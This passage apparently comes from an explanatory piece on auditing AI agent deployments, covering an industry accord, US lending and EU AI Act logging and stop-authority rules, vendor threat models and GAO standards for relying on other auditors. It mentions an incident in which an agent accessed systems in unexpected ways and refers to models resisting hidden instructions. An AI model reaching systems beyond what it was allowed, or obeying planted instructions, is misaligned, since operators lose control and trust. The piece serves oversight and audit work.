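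The accord does cover one issue that matters for agents. The companies' controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and the Hugging Face incident fits the description of unexpected access well. An auditor could check this by tracing which systems each internal agent can reach and testing the barriers, but the published commitments do not say whether the auditors will have the access to do so.

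Regulated businesses face older requirements. Guda and colleagues explain that US lenders must give accurate reasons when they refuse someone credit, so a lender that uses agents needs records that let it reconstruct each decision. Access reviews also require a justification for every account that accesses customers' financial data. But the main US guidance on how banks should manage their models, which regulators revised in April 2026, explicitly excludes agents because they are new and changing quickly. In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require automatic logs and people with the authority to stop the system. An audit of signals and responses would produce much of the evidence that a deployment meets both requirements.

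OpenAI suggests that organisations ask outside vendors for threat models and past security audits before connecting an agent to their services. The invented shop could have avoided its second finding by asking the hosting contractor for the network rules before signing the contract.

GAO requires auditors who use other auditors' work to obtain evidence of those auditors' qualifications and independence, and to decide whether the scope, quality and timing of the work make it reliable for the new purpose. If the shop's model vendor publishes its auditor's conclusions in 2027, they may help to show how well the model resists hidden instructions, but they will not cover the shop's search server or its refund cap.
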